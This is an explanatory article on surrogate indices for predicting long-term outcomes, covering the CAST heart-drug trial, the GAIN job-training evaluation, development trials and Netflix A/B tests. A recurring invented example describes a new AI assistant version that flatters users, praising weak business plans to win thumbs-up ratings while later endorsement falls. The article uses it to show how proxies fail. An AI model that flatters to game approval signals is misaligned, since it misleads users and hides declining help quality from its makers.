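# Surrogate indices: predicting long-term user outcomes from short-term signals

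## Why an early signal can mislead about a later outcome

A surrogate index is a prediction of a delayed outcome from early measurements. An agency that runs a job-training programme wants to know who will be in work nine years from now, and a streaming service wants to know whether a redesigned home page will keep its subscribers through next year. Both must decide sooner. So the agency looks at earnings in the first few quarters, the service looks at hours watched in the first two weeks, and each uses records of earlier people to estimate what outcomes usually follow such figures. Statisticians call the early measurement a surrogate because it stands in for the outcome that matters, and online platforms often call it a proxy metric. The surrogate index is a person's expected outcome, given the surrogates and what was known about that person before the programme or redesign.

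Much of the thinking about surrogates comes from medicine, where waiting for outcomes is expensive. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the statistics of surrogates, points out that long trials also delay research, because scientists have to see the results of one treatment before they can improve on it. Surrogates can also make trials smaller. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, describe a trial of the drug finasteride against prostate cancer that might have needed more than 50,000 men if its outcome had been symptoms or death. With a biopsy result as the surrogate, it needed about a third as many. In some studies, waiting longer would not help. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, mention nutrition studies, in which few participants can keep to a prescribed diet long enough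 for heart disease to develop.

A randomised experiment is the cleanest way to learn what a treatment does, whether the treatment is a drug, a training course or a new home page. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average in age, health, habits and every other characteristic, measured or not. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference, and the average difference is the treatment effect. Online platforms call such an experiment, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product, an A/B test.

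Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about the outcomes an experiment measures. A two-week A/B test gives a sound estimate of the treatment's effect on viewing in those two weeks. Predicting the effect on next year's subscriptions relies on the link between viewing and staying in older data, where viewing was not randomised. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, use free time as an example, because people who have more of it watch more and are also more likely to keep the subscription. This is confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome, so that the two correlate even if neither causes the other.

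An early signal can also mislead because a surrogate that predicts one long-term outcome well may be useless for predicting another. The outcome can be a behaviour, such as staying subscribed or coming back next month. It can be stated satisfaction, as reported in a survey. Or it can be later endorsement, which is a user's judgement, on reflection and after the consequences are known, that the help was good. These outcomes can easily differ for the same user. Someone may keep paying for an AI assistant out of habit, tick "satisfied" in a survey, and conclude half a year later that its advice about a loan was bad.

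### The heart-drug trial

For Fleming and DeMets, the classic example of an unreliable surrogate comes from cardiology. Some heart attack survivors have many premature beats, which are contractions out of step with the regular rhythm. These irregular rhythms were associated with almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications, especially sudden death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors inferred that they would also prevent deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for people with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although nobody had run a trial to see whether fewer patients died. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, still without such a trial.

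Many doctors were so confident in the drugs that they thought such a trial unethical, since it would deny treatment to half the patients, but the trial went ahead. Mike Lauer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalled their objection in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and monitored the heartbeat. Only patients whose premature beats subsided were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this first step, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The trial was an unusually direct test of the surrogate because every patient in the comparison had already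 shown the response that doctors took as a sign of protection.

After an average of ten months of follow-up, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent sudden deaths, but there were 43 among patients taking them and 16 among those on placebo. Later results implicated moricizine as well.

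The trial assigned the drugs at random and counted deaths, so there is little doubt that they harmed these patients. It is less clear how far the harm extends to other patients. The *Preliminary report* left that open, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's present use, argues that doctors have since applied the result to heart conditions that the trial never covered. The mechanism is also uncertain, and Fleming and DeMets concede that they can only speculate about it. The premature beats may have been largely a sign of a damaged heart, which would explain why suppressing them did no good. It would not explain why deaths rose, so the drugs must also have caused harm in some other way.

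### The surrogate paradox and its causes

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox and defined it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a good effect on the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) uses a looser definition, in which the surrogate and the outcome need only be strongly correlated. The looser definition is the one that matters in practice, because we can see a correlation in past records but usually don't know whether the surrogate affects the outcome.

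An early signal can mislead about a later outcome in three ways. The treatment might harm the outcome directly, without passing through the surrogate. The correlation between the surrogate and the outcome might come from confounding. Or the treatment might change the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a paper on eye measurements as early signs of brain disease, presents these as questions that VanderWeele would ask about any proposed surrogate.

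A treatment can affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets give this explanation the most weight and illustrate it with cholesterol. They cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and various drugs, which lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as expected, but the treatments also did harm that didn't come through cholesterol. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality ended up 1% higher. Yet a later trial of simvastatin, which cut cholesterol by 25%, found total mortality 30% lower. Whether cholesterol is a good surrogate therefore depends on the treatment.

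Even showing that each link is harmless for every person does not rule out harm. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which a treatment leaves some people with worse outcomes, although it worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. This can happen only if the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate.

Confounding can make a prediction wrong even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose a new home page affects subscriptions only by changing how much people watch. The past correlation between viewing and staying subscribed still partly reflects how much free time people have, which the new page does not change, so a prediction based on that correlation overstates the page's effect. Bibaut and colleagues consider this problem common on subscription services. If the hidden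 cause is strong enough, the correlation can even be positive when extra viewing drives people away, and the prediction then has the wrong sign. Margueritte and colleagues explain that randomising the treatment, here the home page, removes confounding between the treatment and the outcome but not between the surrogate and the outcome, and that experimenters often cannot assign the surrogate itself. For example, a platform can choose which page people see but not how much they watch.

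The remaining cause, which can mislead even without bypass or confounding, is that a change can affect users differently. It is the easiest cause to overlook because average viewing still improves. Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that strongly raises viewing among subscribers who were never likely to leave but slightly lowers it among those about to leave, so average viewing rises while retention falls.

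A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. For each person, let *a* be the change in the surrogate that the treatment causes, and let *b* be the change in the outcome that one unit of the surrogate causes. If the surrogate carries the whole effect, and carries it in proportion, then the treatment effect on the outcome is the average of *a* × *b*:

average(*a* × *b*) = average(*a*) × average(*b*) + covariance(*a*, *b*)

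The covariance between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome is negative when the treatment raises the surrogate most in people for whom it matters least. In a hypothetical example, a treatment leads half of subscribers to watch three more hours, which has no effect on whether they stay. The other half watch one hour less, and each hour they watch raises their retention by one percentage point. Average viewing rises by one hour, and an hour of viewing raises retention by half a point on average, so multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of half a point. Retention actually falls by half a point, because it drops by one point in the second group and doesn't change in the first.

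Margueritte and colleagues show that a surrogate's average effect matching the average effect on the outcome in an earlier experiment proves little. Multiplying any single measurement that the treatment moved by a suitable constant makes the two averages agree. If viewing rose by two hours and retention by one point, a surrogate that predicts half a point of retention per hour of viewing fits perfectly. So would a suitable multiple of the number of searches, or of anything else that changed.

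Statisticians have since looked for conditions that rule out the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) credits Yin and colleagues (2020) with testable conditions that are sufficient, and almost necessary, to rule it out on average. However, these conditions concern the observed data, and a new treatment may do something that no earlier treatment did.

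### An invented example: thumbs-up and later endorsement

The following figures are invented. An AI assistant has a thumbs-up button, and its makers care about later endorsement. In past data, 70% of users who gave a thumbs-up later endorsed the answer, against 40% of the rest. With the current version, 20% of users give a thumbs-up, so overall endorsement is

0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 40% = 46%.

An A/B test of a new version finds that thumbs-up has risen to 30%. Nobody can know yet what these users will think in six months, so the makers apply the surrogate index, which here is just the pair of past rates:

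0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 40% = 49%.

The index predicts a gain of three points, and on that evidence the makers would release the new version.

Now suppose the extra thumbs-up come from flattery, meaning agreement or praise that wins approval whether or not it is warranted. When a user shares a business plan, the current version lists its weak points and gets no rating, while the new version calls it excellent and gets a thumbs-up. Only 30% of the users won over this way later endorse the answer. The table assumes that under the current version these users would have endorsed the answer at the same 40% rate as everyone else who gave no thumbs-up, and that the new version changes nothing for other users.

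| Users | Share of all users | Endorsement, current version | Index prediction, new version | Actual endorsement, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up with either version | 20% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up only with the new version | 10% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| No thumbs-up with either version | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All users | 100% | 46% | 49% | 45% |

Endorsement falls from 46% to 45%. The whole error is in the middle group, where the index predicts 70% and the true rate is 30%, and two of the causes described above contribute to it. One is confounding, because in the past data a good answer tended to earn both the thumbs-up and the later endorsement, but the click itself didn't improve anyone's business plan. If flattery had only added clicks without changing the quality of the help, the middle group would have stayed at 40% and overall endorsement at 46%. Confounding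 therefore accounts for the predicted three-point rise that didn't happen. The additional one-point fall is due to a bypass. Praise replaced criticism that some users would have been glad of later, and that loss lowered endorsement by a route other than the thumbs-up.

Checking whether the surrogate still correlates with the outcome would not catch any of this, because users of the new version who gave a thumbs-up still endorse more often than those who didn't (57% against 40%). Comparing endorsement between the two versions, once the consequences are known, would reveal the flattery. But the difference is one percentage point, and to detect it reliably (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success), the makers would need later verdicts from nearly 40,000 users of each version.

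## A job-training trial in California: the surrogate index and its assumptions

In the late 1980s the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. The trial covered six counties, and Riverside became the best known because its programme appeared to raise earnings the most. Riverside urged people to take any job they could get, while other counties put more weight on training. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group that could not use its extra services. Researchers followed both groups for nine years through unemployment-insurance records. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

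In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested whether that figure could have been predicted from the first six quarters of data. They predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Whether an agency could expect the same accuracy elsewhere depends on assumptions it usually cannot check. The paper circulated as a working paper from 2019, and the final version, for the *Review of Economic Studies*, dates from September 2025.

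### What each sample lacks

The method combines data from the experiment, where the long-term outcome has not happened yet, with older records that include the long-term outcome but not the treatment.

| Sample | Background facts (*X*) | Treatment (*W*) | Surrogates (*S*) | Long-term outcome (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment (*E*) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Learning data (*O*) | yes | no | yes | yes |

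To imitate this situation, Athey and colleagues hid part of the GAIN data from themselves. They treated Riverside as the experiment and left out its later outcomes. The learning data covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, but not who had been in the programme. The surrogates were each person's employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, and the long-term outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person worked. The researchers could later compare their prediction with the real result in the hidden data. The economist Robert LaLonde had popularised this kind of test in 1986, for other ways of estimating the effects of training programmes.

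### Three assumptions

Write *Y*(1) for the outcome a person would have with the treatment and *Y*(0) for the outcome without it, and likewise *S*(1) and *S*(0) for the surrogates. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". *Unconfoundedness* then requires that, among people in the experiment with the same background facts, treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared either way:

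*W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, in *E*

Random assignment guarantees this.

*Surrogacy* is a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed for clinical trials in 1989:

*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, in *E*

If surrogacy holds, two people in Riverside with the same background and the same first six quarters of work, pay and welfare have the same job prospects on average, even if only one of them went through GAIN. This rules out any effect of the treatment on the outcome that bypasses the surrogates. Less obviously, it also rules out confounding between the surrogates and the outcome. Suppose a new home page adds two hours to everyone's viewing. Among subscribers who watched ten hours, those with the new page would have watched only eight with the old one, so they probably have less free time than the others and are less likely to stay. Which page they saw therefore helps predict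 whether they stay, even if the page affects staying only through viewing.

Surrogacy can also fail when a treatment changes the surrogate mainly in people whose long-term outcome depends little on it, like the home page that raises viewing among subscribers who would have stayed anyway. David McKenzie gives another example in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, drawing on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose women who work at 23 usually work at 30, but a subsidy changes early employment only among those who would not work without it. For these women, working at 23 is a poor predictor of working at 30. McKenzie would have more confidence in an index built from several rounds of varied data, including some collected while the women were not receiving the subsidy.

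*Comparability* connects the two samples. With *P* for the sample a person belongs to, it requires

*P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

Comparability requires that people with the same background and early record have the same distribution of later outcomes in both samples. The learning data must also include people like those in the experiment. Athey and colleagues believe that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. McKenzie would worry about this assumption if, for instance, an agency ran a job-training trial in Guatemala but learned the link between early and later employment from Mexican social security records.

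Nobody can test these assumptions with only the two incomplete samples, because no record contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that such data could not contradict the core conditions taken together.

An analyst can still make surrogacy more plausible by using more surrogates. A school programme might raise wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics score would miss the last two. Athey and colleagues also discuss an advertising case that resembles the flattery problem. If an index based on clicks were learned from informative advertisements, where people who click often go on to buy, it would predict extra sales from a clickbait advertisement that interests nobody in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

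### From the assumptions to the index

In symbols, the surrogate index, which the analyst estimates from the learning data, is

μ(*s*, *x*, *O*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, in *O*]

Here E[ ] means an average. The assumptions allow this index to replace the missing outcome. Leaving out *X* to keep the notation short, the average long-term outcome in one arm of the experiment, with *w* equal to 1 or 0, is

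E[*Y* | *W* = *w*, in *E*]

= E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *W* = *w*, in *E*] | *W* = *w*, in *E* ], by averaging within each surrogate value and then across values

= E[ E[*Y* | *S*, in *E*] | *W* = *w*, in *E* ], by surrogacy

= E[ μ(*S*, *O*) | *W* = *w*, in *E* ], by comparability.

Because of unconfoundedness, the difference between the two arms is the treatment effect, usually written τ:

τ = E[ μ(*S*, *O*) | *W* = 1, in *E* ] − E[ μ(*S*, *O*) | *W* = 0, in *E* ]

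Everything on the right-hand side is available early. The analyst learns μ from the older records, computes it for each person in the experiment, and compares the two groups' averages.

The calculation is even simpler if the index is a weighted sum of the surrogates, μ = γ₀ + γ₁*s*₁ + … + γₖ*s*ₖ, plus terms for background facts, which randomisation balances between the groups. Then

predicted effect = γ₁ × (effect on *s*₁) + … + γₖ × (effect on *s*ₖ)

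In the thumbs-up example, past endorsement was 30 points higher among users who clicked, and the new version raised the share who clicked by 10 points, so the predicted effect is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. With several surrogates, the coefficients determine how much each early result counts, replacing a manager's hunch. But a weighted sum can fit poorly if a surrogate matters more for some people than for others.

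Another route to the same quantity uses the surrogate score, which is the probability that someone in the experiment received the treatment, given their surrogates and background:

ρ(*s*, *x*) = Pr(*W* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, in *E*)

This method uses the actual nine-year outcomes in the learning data rather than predicting each person's outcome. The analyst averages those outcomes twice, once with extra weight on people whose early record looks like a programme participant's and once with extra weight on people whose early record looks like a control's. Further weights correct for the different mix of people in the two samples. The estimated effect is the first average minus the second.

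A doubly robust estimator combines both approaches and is right in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities are right. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, established this property and found an error in the original formula, which the final version of *The Surrogate Index* corrects. The estimator gives extra protection against badly fitted models, but if the surrogacy or comparability assumption is false, all three estimators converge to the same wrong answer as the samples grow.

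### What six quarters of data predicted

Athey and colleagues compared the three estimators with what they call the naive estimate, which assumes the long-term effect equals the average effect observed so far. The figures below are in percentage points of employment, and the experimental benchmark is 6.4.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | Surrogate score | Doubly robust |
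|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

After six quarters, the programme's average effect on employment was 11.7 points, nearly double the nine-year figure, because the early gains later faded. The index allowed for this by using records from the other three sites, which showed how much early employment usually lasts. For earnings, the index used six quarters of data to predict a gain of $239 a quarter, while the naive estimate was $327 and the true effect was $249. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted an employment gain of 1.1 points, which was too low. The naive estimate was closer to the true effect, but only because the effect was still rising.

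This is a good result, but it is easy to read too much into the 0.3-point gap between the prediction of 6.1 and the benchmark of 6.4. The benchmark has a standard error of 1.2 points, so any prediction between about 4 and 9 would have been compatible with it, and data from only three quarters were enough to produce one. The long-term outcome also includes the first six quarters, which contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the real forecast concerns only the other 4.4. The paper also states that an index built on all 36 quarters must reproduce the benchmark exactly, yet it reports 5.8, so differences of half a point evidently arise from details of the estimation.

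The learning data were also unusually suitable because they came from the same state and trial and contained the same measurements. The working paper had used a different design. As McKenzie describes, it used an index learned from Riverside's treatment group to predict outcomes at the other three sites. The final version still claims that a single index predicts how effects differ between sites, but its main results are for Riverside alone.

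The abstract's claim that the index reduces standard errors by 35% also needs a correction. In the employment results, the index has a standard error of 0.6 points with six quarters of data, half the benchmark's 1.2. The naive estimate with all 36 quarters, which also estimates the nine-year effect, has a standard error of 1.0. Compared with that, the reduction is 40%, though rounding could put it anywhere from about 32% to 48%. The 35% figure could therefore come from a comparison with the naive estimate, but not with the paper's stated benchmark.

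A surrogate index can give a more precise estimate of a programme's effect than the long-term outcome itself. Over nine years, people gain and lose jobs for many reasons unrelated to GAIN, and this noise makes the measured effect uncertain. The index leaves out variation that the early record cannot predict. If surrogacy holds, this makes the estimate more precise without removing any of the programme's effect. If it doesn't, the index may also leave out part of that effect, and the smaller standard error does not account for the omission.

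### Testing the assumptions with the hidden data

Athey and colleagues then used the hidden outcomes to test surrogacy in Riverside. They checked whether being in the programme still helped to predict nine-year employment after accounting for the surrogates and background facts. With surrogate data from one quarter, it did, with a remaining difference of 5.2 points. With data from six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. That result is consistent with surrogacy, but also with a difference of up to 2 points.

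The comparability assumption failed. After adjusting for background and six quarters of surrogates, nine-year employment was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than at the other sites, almost three standard errors from zero. With twelve quarters of surrogates, the gap was 1.5 points, five standard errors from zero. With six quarters of surrogates, the earnings gap was $74 a quarter, which is large compared with a treatment effect of $249.

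Yet the prediction was accurate, and the paper's formulas for bias help to explain how. They describe what the estimators miss in large samples when one or both assumptions fail. In the formulas, ρ is the share of people in the experiment who receive the treatment, μ(*s*, *w*, *E*) is the average long-term outcome in the experiment among people with surrogates *s* and treatment *w*, and μ(*s*, *E*) is the average over both arms. Leaving out background facts again:

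surrogacy bias = E[ (μ(*S*, 1, *E*) − μ(*S*, 0, *E*)) × ρ(*S*)(1 − ρ(*S*)) / (ρ(1 − ρ)) ]

comparability bias = E[ (μ(*S*, *E*) − μ(*S*, *O*)) × (ρ(*S*) − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ)) ]

true effect = predicted effect + surrogacy bias + comparability bias

Both averages are taken over everyone in the experiment. Surrogacy bias depends on the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same surrogates. Comparability bias depends on the gap between the two samples, weighted by ρ(*S*) − ρ, which is positive for surrogate values that are more common among treated people and negative for those that are less common. These weights average to zero, so a gap that is the same for everyone adds no bias. If Riverside's job market lowered everyone's outcomes by the same amount, the predictions for both arms were too high by that amount, and the error cancelled when Athey and colleagues subtracted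 one from the other. A failed comparability test therefore doesn't show that the predicted effect is wrong. The effect would be wrong if the gap between the sites differed between people with good and bad early records, which a single average gap cannot show.

#### The formulas applied to the thumbs-up example

The flattering assistant example shows both biases. Suppose half of the users in the A/B test get the new version, so ρ = 0.5. Of the users with the new version, 30% give a thumbs-up, compared with 20% of those with the current version, which makes 25% overall. So 60% of the users who give a thumbs-up have the new version, and ρ(*S*) = 0.6 for them. Among users who give a thumbs-up, the endorsement rate is 56.7% with the new version, 70% with the current one, and 62% for both together. The index gives 70% for this group because it was learned from earlier users, who had only the current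 version. For users who don't give a thumbs-up, all four figures are 40%, so they add nothing to either bias.

surrogacy bias = 0.25 × (0.567 − 0.70) × (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.5) = −0.032

comparability bias = 0.25 × (0.62 − 0.70) × (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = −0.008

true effect = 0.030 − 0.032 − 0.008 = −0.010

Most of the four-point error comes from the failure of surrogacy, because among users who click, those with the flattering version are less likely to endorse the answer later. Comparability also fails, because nobody in the older data clicked because of the new flattery. How much of the error counts as each depends partly on the design of the test. If only one user in a hundred got the new version, nearly all of the error would count as surrogacy bias, even though the flattery would do the same harm to each user who got it.

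### How wide the answer becomes without an assumption

An analyst who doubts an assumption can calculate which effects remain possible without it. In Riverside, the possible effects are limited because the share of quarters worked must lie between 0 and 100%. With six quarters of surrogates, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points if comparability holds but surrogacy is dropped. If surrogacy is kept and comparability dropped, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the early data would not be enough to show that the programme helped if either assumption were dropped. For an outcome without a maximum or minimum, the data alone would not rule out any effect.

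The ranges shrink if the analyst limits how badly an assumption can fail. Suppose the assistant's makers accept comparability and believe that, among users with the same thumbs-up response, the new version changes later endorsement by at most *c*. The paper's formula then gives a range of 0.030 ± 0.987*c*. The predicted gain could disappear once *c* passes about three percentage points. To conclude that the new version helps, its makers would have to rule out even that modest amount of harm from a version that praises weak business plans.

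Researchers are still working on this problem. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, show how to calculate the long-term effect under any assumed link between treatment and outcome that remains after accounting for the surrogates and background characteristics. If the link is unknown, they derive the range of possible effects. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, handle hidden confounders using variables that partly reflect them, and apply the method to Job Corps, another American training programme. Both methods still require outside knowledge, either about how badly surrogacy fails or about which variables reflect the hidden confounders.

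### A test on nine development trials

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched real long-term effects, with GAIN as one entry. According to Chen and Ritzwoller, by 2022 researchers had already used the method to predict how free tuition affects college completion and how crop-monitoring technology affects farmers' revenue in Paraguay, and Twitter had used it to evaluate changes to its platform.

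Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader check, using nine randomised trials in developing countries with follow-ups of between 5 and 20 years:

- Conditional cash payments to families in Colombia and Mexico
- Cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda
- School uniforms and HIV education in Kenya
- Deworming pills in Kenya
- Assets and training for very poor households in India
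- Psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan
- A programme for teenage girls in Bangladesh

For each trial, they first calculated the real long-term effect. Then they removed the long-term outcomes, learned an index from the control group, and used it to predict the effect. Because they learned the index from the same trial, comparability was as plausible as possible, so they were mainly testing surrogacy. They compared five ways of building the index, from a regression on the single best surrogate to machine learning, each with and without background facts.

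All ten versions underestimated the effects on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome, and the shortfall was statistically significant in seven. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the predictions captured roughly half of it or less. Bernard and colleagues report the bias as negative because they define it as prediction minus truth. The formulas above use truth minus prediction, which would make the same error positive. Standard errors were about half as large as those from the real long-term outcomes, much as in Riverside.

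Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the surrogates missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Deworming, for instance, may raise adult income through schooling, which the surveys recorded, and through social and emotional skills, which they may not have. If the unmeasured effects go in the same direction as the measured ones, the index counts only part of the benefit.

The other explanation is that the predictions were too close to the average. In the cases they examined, a one-unit difference in people's real outcomes went with a difference of only about 0.12 in the predictions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect index varies less than the outcome. It leaves out unpredictable variation, which also makes it more precise. If surrogacy and comparability hold, such an index still gives the right average effect. Bernard and colleagues also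 found no clear relation between how well an index predicted individual outcomes and how badly it missed the treatment effect. Missing routes therefore seem the more convincing explanation, although shrinkage by the machine-learning methods may have contributed.

Other patterns were less certain. Predictions further into the future were not clearly worse. The absolute error was larger for complex programmes than for simple ones (0.107 against 0.059 standard deviations), but with only 16 treatments the difference could be chance. Adding background facts made the underestimates slightly worse. Bernard and colleagues suspect that leaving out these facts introduced some confounding, which raised the predictions and happened to offset part of the shortfall. They advise against relying on this offset.

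Bernard and colleagues mainly advise using the index but treating its prediction as a reasonable lower bound on the benefit. That seems too strong as a general rule. The version they studied most closely had an average error of −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so many individual predictions were too high. The trials were also atypical, because researchers tend to run long follow-ups when early results look strong and lasting. Bernard and colleagues say this may make the method look better than it is.

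In other settings, the index can overestimate effects on average. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers learning data in which people received further investments after the first treatment. Those investments improve the long-term outcome, and an index fitted to these data includes that improvement in what it predicts from the early signals, so it exaggerates the effect of a new treatment. Confounding often exaggerates effects too. The flattering assistant also does harm that the early signals miss, so the true gain could be smaller than the predicted three points.

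Experimenters usually collect background facts that predict the outcome, because these make an ordinary trial more precise. Bernard and colleagues argue that those who plan to use a surrogate index should put more effort into measuring the ways the treatment might work and, where possible, the hidden causes that affect both these and the outcome. In the nine trials, the most useful surrogates were often earlier measurements of the outcome, such as income after four years when the outcome was income after nine, or necessary steps towards it, such as sitting the school-leaving exam before going to college.

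## Netflix: two weeks of data against two months in 200 A/B tests

Netflix built a surrogate index using only early values of the outcome itself, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) call an autosurrogate. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, their paper, examines how often a decision made with two weeks of data would have matched one made with two months.

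The 200 tests all concerned personalisation algorithms, the software that chooses what each member sees, and together they compared 1,098 new versions with control groups. The long-term outcome was a daily metric, averaged over the 63 days after a member entered the test. Zhang and colleagues do not name the metric, but hours of viewing will do as an illustration. The index uses only the first 14 days:

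predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁*Y*₁ + β₂*Y*₂ + … + β₁₄*Y*₁₄

Here *Y*₁ is the member's figure on day 1, *Y*₂ is the figure on day 2, and so on. The weights β come from a linear regression. As in Riverside, the predicted effect is the difference in average index between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues tried two sources of learning data. One was records from the 63 days before the test, which cover the same members but at an earlier time of year and with the old version of the product. The other was a different A/B test in the same area of the product. With either source, the average error across all versions was close to zero.

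### Precision and recall

Suppose Netflix launches a new version whenever its effect is positive and statistically significant. Call a version a winner if it passes that test with the full two months of data. *Precision* is the share of versions launched using the index that are winners. *Recall* is the share of winners that Netflix would launch using the index. If Netflix used the index and launched only one version, which was one of many winners, precision would be perfect but recall would be low, so a company needs to know both.

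Precision was 79% and recall 65%, and the two decisions agreed for about 95% of versions. The index never recommended launching a version that the two-month data showed to be significantly harmful. If the 95% refers to decisions to launch, these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Index: launch | Index: don't launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months: launch | 68 | 37 | 105 |
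| Two months: don't launch | 18 | 975 | 993 |
| Total | 86 | 1,012 | 1,098 |

Only about one version in ten was a winner, so a manager who never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time. That makes the index's 95% much less impressive. Recall, the share of winners the index caught, is more informative, and it was about two-thirds.

The absence of harmful launches is reassuring, but there were only about 86 launches. Even if these were independent, a true rate of harmful launches of up to 3% would be compatible with seeing none. They are not fully independent, because versions in the same test share a control group.

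### A conflict in the published percentages

Zhang and colleagues describe the 95% in their introduction as agreement about which versions to ship, but in their abstract and results as agreement between statistical conclusions. Each conclusion is a significant gain, a significant loss, or neither.

About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, compared with about 79% of the two-month results. The index therefore missed a significant two-month effect for at least 7.5% of versions, so the two methods can agree on whether a result is a significant gain, a significant loss or unclear at most 92.5% of the time. The 95% can't be this three-way agreement. Agreement about launches can still reach 95%, because a significant loss and an unclear result both lead to a decision not to launch.

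The same percentages show that the index is weak at detecting harm. About 231 versions had significant effects at two months. If 105 of them were winners, the other 126 or so were harmful. The index found about 148 significant effects, of which 86 were launches, so it can have flagged no more than about 62 versions as harmful, about half as many. This matters little to Netflix if it launches only clear winners. But a company that also ships changes with no detectable harm, perhaps because they are cheaper to run, would ship many harmful ones.

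### Shared days and shared luck

Part of the agreement is automatic, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. If a new home page added nine minutes of viewing a day for two weeks and nothing afterwards, the 63-day average would still rise by two minutes a day.

Chance also pushes the two results in the same direction. If random assignment puts more heavy viewers into the group with the new page, that group will probably watch more in both the first two weeks and the following seven, whatever the page does. A stricter check would predict only days 15 to 63, using one random half of the members for the prediction and the other half for the outcome.

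But some disagreements come from chance rather than errors in the index. At the usual 5% significance level, about 2.5% of versions with no effect will look like winners. That could be up to 27 of the 1,098 versions here, so some of the 37 missed winners may have looked like winners only by chance.

### Why the index missed winners

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the index produced fewer significant results than direct measurement, even though its estimates varied less. A likely explanation is that the index underestimates lasting effects. Suppose members who watch an hour a day more than average in the first two weeks watch only 0.6 hours a day more over the full 63 days, because some of the extra viewing was temporary. The index learns to multiply early differences by 0.6. If a new page then permanently adds an hour a day, the index predicts an increase of only 0.6 hours a day.

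Multiplying by 0.6 shrinks the random error by the same proportion as the effect, so the estimate varies less from test to test but is no easier to distinguish from zero. Measuring for two months does make an effect easier to detect, because daily ups and downs average out over more days.

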